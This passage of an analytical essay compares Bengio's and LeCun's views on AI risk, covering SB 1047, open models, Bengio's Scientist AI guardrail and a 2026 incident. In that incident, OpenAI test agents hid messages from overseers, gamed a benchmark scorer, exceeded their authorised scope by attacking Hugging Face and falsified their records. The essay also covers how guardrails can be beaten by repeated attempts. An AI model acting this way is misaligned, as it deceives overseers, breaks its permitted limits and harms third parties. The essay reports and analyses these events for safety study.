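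In the essay, Bengio also answers the argument that Hinton had parodied. His main example is biological weapons, which an attacker can prepare in secret and release all at once. People seldom use them in war because the disease might spread back to the attacker, but that risk would not deter a machine whose goal was to eliminate humanity. The example doesn't show that such a machine is likely, and LeCun's point about the laboratory work also applies.

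Bengio's demand for strong evidence of safety is reasonable if the basic case for danger is plausible, but nobody applies that standard to every new technology. LeCun calls the doomsday scenarios "preposterous", so he sees no reason to accept the burden of proof. He objects more to the essay's premise than to any single answer in it.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the disagreement extended to whether California should pass a bill, SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, wanted developers of the largest models to test them and adopt safety plans. The July version, described in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not create an unreasonable risk of critical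 harm, such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. It also allowed California's attorney general to sue developers who broke the rules.

The bill did not ban open release, but it covered versions that other people made by fine-tuning. Even if Meta trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, it would be responsible if someone else removed the refusals. Its lawyers might decide that the only safe choice was not to release the model. The largest model in Meta's latest release, Llama 3.1, had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 38% of the threshold, so the rules would probably have applied to its successors. The article compares the rules to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody will turn a truck into a bomb, but grants that strict rules make sense if large models threaten humanity's existence.

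LeCun opposed the bill. Lovely (2024), who supports it, quotes him in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* as warning that without open models there would be no AI start-ups and no academic research on large models, and adding that "Meta will be fine". His objection also rested partly on a technical forecast. In September, after Hinton endorsed a letter from more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, LeCun said that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, he thought they were naive about how difficult the next steps would be.

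Bengio supported the bill, as did Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it the "bare minimum" because it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. They saw a real possibility that some catastrophic risks would emerge "within years, rather than decades".

A week later, in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) wrote that he had supported open source all his life but did not view it as an end in itself. He said that people were using one open model to make child sexual abuse images on a massive scale, against its developer's terms, and that "we can never go back". He noted that the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, an exception written for open models,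 but said that compliance would not be trivial for much more advanced open models. LeCun was therefore right that the bill might prevent some releases, though Bengio thought it should do so in some cases.

The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. LeCun had wanted this outcome, but Bengio could largely accept Newsom's reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. LeCun had also complained in 2023 about "arbitrary limits on computation levels". But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not mention open models.

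### Charges of motive

Meta, LeCun's employer, had a commercial interest in his position. The Decoder suggests that Meta may have wanted its models to become a standard platform, like Google's Android for phones, so it could earn money from additional services. But LeCun had wanted Meta to be more open before it released Llama 2, and according to The Decoder, he may have started the strategy. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and has not changed his view, even though Meta has become less open. His new company gives him an interest in openness too, but he chose that business after decades of arguing for open research.

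The opposing charge is regulatory capture. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes this as a leading company using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate smaller and open competitors. LeCun said Hinton and Bengio were helping such companies by accident, so he was criticising the effect of their warnings, not their motives. Hinton pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely. LeCun also said that week that he had not accused the company heads of lying, and that some were "genuinely worried" but had a "superiority complex".

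He was less generous in November 2026, when he said that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models "and he would stay in control", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026). Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models.

SB 1047 offered a partial test of the charge. The bill would have been harder on open models than on closed ones, so a company that wanted to suppress open competitors had a reason to support it. Google and OpenAI opposed it, as did Meta. Anthropic asked for changes and eventually judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. These positions don't look like a joint campaign by the leading developers. By July 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about open models, and they stood to gain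 from restrictions.

Commercial interests can explain which arguments companies pay to spread and which bills they fight, and they are a good reason to ask for independent checks of a company's claims. But if a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning isn't evidence for or against the danger. The same is true of praise for open models from a company that profits from them. Accusations of self-interest also don't explain why Bengio, an academic with no model to protect, changed his mind, or why LeCun kept his view after leaving Meta.

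### Open models in 2026

By July 2026 the gap between open and closed models had become small enough to alarm Washington. Il Foglio described Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as equal to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, without citing a test. According to Fortune, researchers found that another open model, GLM-5.2, could identify many of the same software flaws as Anthropic's closed Mythos, but there was no sign that it could combine those flaws into a working attack and carry it out by itself, as Mythos could. Fortune expected some open model to do this within months.

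This is evidence against LeCun's expectation that language models would stay too weak to worry about. In his UN speech he called LLMs "not very smart" but again made an exception for coding and mathematics. Coding is the most important skill for finding and exploiting software flaws, but he still considered the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons "very widely overstated".

New evidence also supports his view that open models help defenders. Il Foglio reports that when an OpenAI program broke into a start-up's systems that July, usage restrictions kept the start-up from using closed models, and it repaired the holes with open ones. The case shows that restricting access can hurt the people it is supposed to protect, though one case can't show that defenders benefit more than attackers.

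The law firm Mishcon de Reya's analysis, *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, treats a model's distance from the most capable closed models as more important than whether it is open. The case for restricting access to a model's parameters is much stronger once the model consistently surpasses human experts at attacking computer systems. Even then, restrictions mainly stop less capable attackers, because well-funded attackers can train their own models or steal someone else's.

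LeCun had argued in 2025 that if the West closed its research, its rivals would "still get access—just with a delay". Bengio can accept this and still want the delay, because a few months would give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. But the delay helps defenders only if they can use the closed models in the meantime, and the start-up could not.

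## AI agents in 2026 and whether machines should have goals

Bengio and LeCun spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Bengio questioned whether it still made sense to ask when AI would reach human level. In a separate session, LeCun said machines might eventually surpass human intelligence, but probably gradually, over decades, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). He expected AI to matter more for amplifying people's intelligence than for replacing it. He called LLMs very useful, but mainly as systems for retrieving information, which he saw as a further step in the history of the printing press.

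Five months later, LLM agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, which seems to go beyond retrieving information. Both men had discussed since 2019 where a machine's goals come from and whether it should have any, and the incident gave them a real case to consider. By then, LeCun had proposed replacing such agents with machines that have explicit objectives, and Bengio with a machine that has no goals of its own in the world.

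### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio founded LawZero to build this machine, which he calls Scientist AI. LawZero launched with about $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025). Bengio said he was responding to evidence that the leading models were developing dangerous behaviours such as deception, hacking and self-preservation.

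He explained the design on a panel in Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026). He said current AI systems can have goals that nobody chose and that conflict with their instructions. Companies add monitors and filters, which he thinks don't work well enough. He would rather change how the network learns. Engineers could keep the same architecture but change the training objective and how they prepare the data.

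An LLM learns from human writing and human approval, whereas Scientist AI would imitate science at its best. Bengio's example is the laws of physics, whose predictions don't depend on whom they help or harm. He says engineers can define training objectives that make a neural network converge on predictions of this kind.

Suppose a man asks an AI whether the restaurant he plans to open will survive. Training on approval favours an encouraging answer, because people tend to rate encouragement highly, while training on accuracy favours an answer close to the survival rate of similar restaurants.

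Scientist AI would give probabilities instead of definite answers. Bengio has long wanted machines to keep every hypothesis that fits the data, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for safety. Engineers have two explanations of how the cooling system in a chemical plant works. On the likelier one, with a probability of 90%, opening a certain valve has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident. On the other, with a probability of 10%, the chance is 20%. The overall risk is then:

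0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or about 2.1%

A system that relied only on the likelier explanation would report a risk about 21 times too low.

A system that only makes predictions is supposed to lack goals because its training would reward accurate answers, not any particular outcome in the world. Russell's robot resists a shutdown because staying on helps it fetch the coffee, but a purely predictive system has no such goal.

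This reasoning is plausible but incomplete. Bengio's guarantee applies to what training converges to, but a real network gets only limited training on limited data. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, as when a public forecast that a bank will fail causes a run on the bank. If training rewarded accuracy in such cases, it would favour self-fulfilling forecasts, which are a way of steering events. Designers would have to prevent this, perhaps by training only on questions whose answers the forecast can't affect.

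### Checking the actions of other systems

A machine that only answers questions can't book a flight or repair a program. Bengio would use Scientist AI as a guardrail around agents that can do such things but that nobody fully trusts. The agent proposes an action, and Scientist AI estimates the probability that it would cause a particular kind of harm. The software blocks the action unless this probability is below a limit *t*:

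P(harm | action) < t

The panel's moderator, Nicholas Thompson, pointed out that somebody has to choose the limit and that some danger remains. Bengio agreed and said that society, not AI systems, should set such limits. He compared the choice to the safety standard for a nuclear plant, which might allow one serious accident in a million years. The right limit also depends on how many actions the agents take. If the limit *t* is 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 actions just below it would cause about ten harmful events.

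Another panellist, the AI researcher Yejin Choi, preferred to teach machines human norms from the start. Bengio asked her about reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Choi answered that no person spends a lifetime maximising a single reward, and that AI should likewise learn to balance many values. But if engineers add those values into one score, the machine still has a single number to maximise, and may raise it in a way they did not intend.

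Critics of Scientist AI doubt that it would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also think it may arrive too late, because AI capabilities are advancing so fast and matching the leading models is so expensive. A guardrail might not need to be as capable as those models, since recognising a harmful plan is often easier than inventing one. But each step of a harmful plan can look harmless on its own, so the guardrail would need to understand what the steps would do together.

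### What the two designs share

LeCun's diagnosis is almost the reverse of Bengio's, since he thinks that explicit objectives, which LLMs lack, are what make a machine controllable.

Bengio's and LeCun's designs overlap. Both men reject imitating people as the basis for a trustworthy machine. Both want a system to predict the consequences of an action before it is carried out, and to use the prediction to prevent harm. LeCun's world model only makes predictions, so without the modules that assign costs and propose actions, his system would be a lot like Bengio's Scientist AI. They disagree mainly about whether the predictor should be part of the machine that pursues the task or separate from it.

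Keeping the predictor inside the machine as a world model is risky, because a planner tends to choose plans that the model misjudges. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 fast but dangerous plans, and its world model wrongly rates 1% of them as safe. Those ten look both fast and harmless, so the planner chooses one of them, and the machine does something dangerous even though the world model was right about 99% of the plans.

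A separate guardrail only partly solves this problem, because the agent can keep proposing new versions of an action until the guardrail approves one. If the guardrail misses 1% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. The guardrail would have to treat repeated attempts as a warning.

Bengio also warned that when machines keep learning after release, earlier safety tests may no longer apply. This affects LeCun's design too, because its fixed guardrails would depend on a world model that keeps changing with experience.

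An advantage of LeCun's design is that engineers would know what goals the machine was pursuing, whereas Bengio's guardrail might be checking an agent with hidden goals. An advantage of Bengio's is that the system judging the agent's actions has no goals of its own. Engineers could combine the two by having a separate predictor without goals check a planner with explicit objectives.

### The attack on Hugging Face

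In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve hidden text from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments intended to isolate them from one another and from outside systems. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the required way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

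OpenAI let three outside researchers study what happened, and both they and OpenAI published reports on 26 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two of the researchers worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, for which they took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

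They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where they got into its servers and copied private records. About 95% of the attacking agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters for hacking requests turned off for the test.

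The agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task within hours, without using the required flaw. But after reading a paper about the benchmark, they concluded that the scorer would examine their records and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues believe this was a mistake, and that the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers. Instead, the agents spent days trying to trick a check that OpenAI wasn't running, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

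The Decoder had reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and counted every motive they found, so one agent can appear in several rows.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
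| Obtain shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| See what turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Other agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, did the counting, and the researchers didn't have time to check it carefully. The researchers generally found that these assistants often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. This is a warning against relying on one LLM to supervise another, and it gives Bengio a reason to want a guardrail with different training.

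### Bengio's explanation

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, posted on 11 September 2026, traces these behaviours to training, though he calls his explanations hypotheses. He cautions that saying a system "seeks" something describes its behaviour and does not imply that it is conscious, just as people say that a plant seeks sunlight.

In his account, a model first learns by imitating text written by people who were pursuing goals, so the patterns it reproduces carry some of those goals. Developers then train it by trial and error, rewarding it for private reasoning that leads to correct answers, for completing tasks with tools, and for behavior that human raters, or AI systems that predict their ratings, approve of.

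After training, the model behaves as if rewards were still coming. Some of the goals behind this behaviour are vague, because a reward for approval doesn't specify what people should approve of, and a model can earn it by flattering or deceiving raters. Bengio then treats the model as an approximate search for actions that achieve its goals. Larger models with more training search better, so he suggests predicting their behaviour by working out what a rational agent with those goals would do.

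Bengio argues that several kinds of misbehaviour follow from this. Models may flatter people because raters like flattery. They may try to stay in operation and gain control because both help with almost any goal, and because human writing is full of characters who want both. Agents whose goals overlap also have a reason to communicate and cooperate. He concludes that the behaviour could become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them.

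Turner's objection to the 2019 debate applies here, since a reward used in training doesn't necessarily become the system's goal. Bengio's argument needs only the weaker claim that the system often behaves as if the reward were its goal. The attack fits that claim well, because nearly all the agents in the sample were looking for ways to satisfy a scorer, and the check they anticipated didn't exist.

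### LeCun's explanation

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar criticism that week, and the US Treasury Secretary had held OpenAI's management responsible.

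The instructions contradict the first part of LeCun's explanation. They told each agent to use only the specified flaw and said it would fail if it used another method. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and one wrote that "the user only authorizes target server". Another refused to take part. The researchers found a handful of cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but they found none in which an agent did so.

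LeCun's statement is easier to defend if "asked" refers to the score and not to the instructions, because the agents did pursue a passing score. But on that reading, he has described a machine that pursues its given objective in a way its makers didn't want, which is what Russell warned him about in 2019.

LeCun's own work suggests a better defence. He has long argued that training an LLM to behave well doesn't really constrain it, and these agents had written instructions that they could read, discuss and ignore. A planner with a large, fixed penalty for touching anyone else's computers would have had a reason to avoid them. The incident therefore supports his criticism of LLMs but doesn't show that his alternative would work.

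LeCun's complaint about the sandboxes is harder to reconcile with his position in 2019, when he thought it absurd that the designers of superintelligent machines would leave out safeguards. He now says some of the leading companies built their safeguards very badly. He can reply that their agents are far from superintelligent, but he then has to explain why the companies will become careful before their machines become much more capable.

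### What each explanation predicts

If bad sandboxes are the main cause, incidents should stop at companies that fix their sandboxes, even if the training stays the same. If training is the main cause, agents should keep looking for other ways out, and the problem should appear wherever developers train agents this way.

OpenAI had a partial test of this just before the attack. Agents had been leaving messages for one another, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the system the agents had misused, which erased the messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. LeCun could say that the repair was poor, but the recurrence is also what Bengio's account predicts, because new agents soon did the same thing without the old messages.

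Another, less severe case didn't involve a hacking test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were using the board to communicate while they retrieved information from the web. So agents don't seem to need an impossible task or a hacking assignment to coordinate in this way.

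The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Bengio would expect this because the companies use similar training, and LeCun would expect it if they all have poor security. The attack can't show which explanation is right either, because the research model's 95% share may only mean that OpenAI ran more copies of it. A better test would be to put differently trained models in the same sandbox, then put one model in several sandboxes.

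The agents cooperated more than Bengio's account of overlapping goals would suggest. They often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ended their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer. Many of those that ended their runs, though not all, thought they had already ruined their chances of passing and so had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain more of their cooperation than self-interest does.

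These sacrifices are also evidence against a simple survival instinct. They are consistent with Russell and Bengio's view that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, because an agent that can no longer pass its test has little reason to preserve itself. They support LeCun's old claim that machines don't need the instincts evolution gave animals, though the lack of such instincts didn't prevent the attack.

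Wijk and colleagues didn't study how the behaviour arose in training or how good OpenAI's safeguards were. They mention that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. If the messages helped those agents earn rewards, training may have made such communication more likely. That would directly support Bengio, but somebody would have to examine the training to find out.

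### Whether both can be right

An incident requires an attempt and a sandbox that fails to stop it:

P(incident) = P(attempt) × P(failure of the sandbox | attempt)

Bengio is mostly explaining why the agents attempted the attack, and LeCun why it wasn't stopped. The incident required both the attempt and the failure to stop it, so LeCun can be right that the attack was preventable and Bengio can be right about the agents' reasons. Bengio also says that cybersecurity matters and that his explanation doesn't excuse the companies.

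Bengio and LeCun still give different advice. Sandboxes are harder to build when they must contain many capable agents. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a hole, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. That agent can then tell the others, which is roughly what happened in July, when hundreds of agents adopted an attack method within hours of its discovery. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

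Scientist AI would have had an easy case to judge, since the agents themselves often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. But like any guardrail, including LeCun's, it would have needed reliable information about what the agents were doing. About 7% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues studied had falsified small parts of those records, mostly as experiments.

### What they said afterwards

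In the Fortune interview, LeCun also blamed "paranoia" inside the companies on effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that he worried more about regulatory capture than about extinction.

Bengio was still worried when he spoke to CBS News for *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*, published on 24 November 2026. The article presents him as someone who helped create modern AI and fears that society isn't ready for what is coming.

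On 12 October LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI wasn't clever enough to control humanity. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) also reports him saying that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. In 2023 he had called these models intrinsically unsafe because such training always leaves gaps. Preventing dangerous answers is also a different problem from preventing dangerous actions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't answering a user's question.

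LeCun added that AI progresses gradually in many areas, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Bengio could agree that standards are needed. But in 2023 LeCun had argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. The attack came mostly from a research model that OpenAI was testing and never planned to sell, so standards that applied only to released products would not have covered that model.
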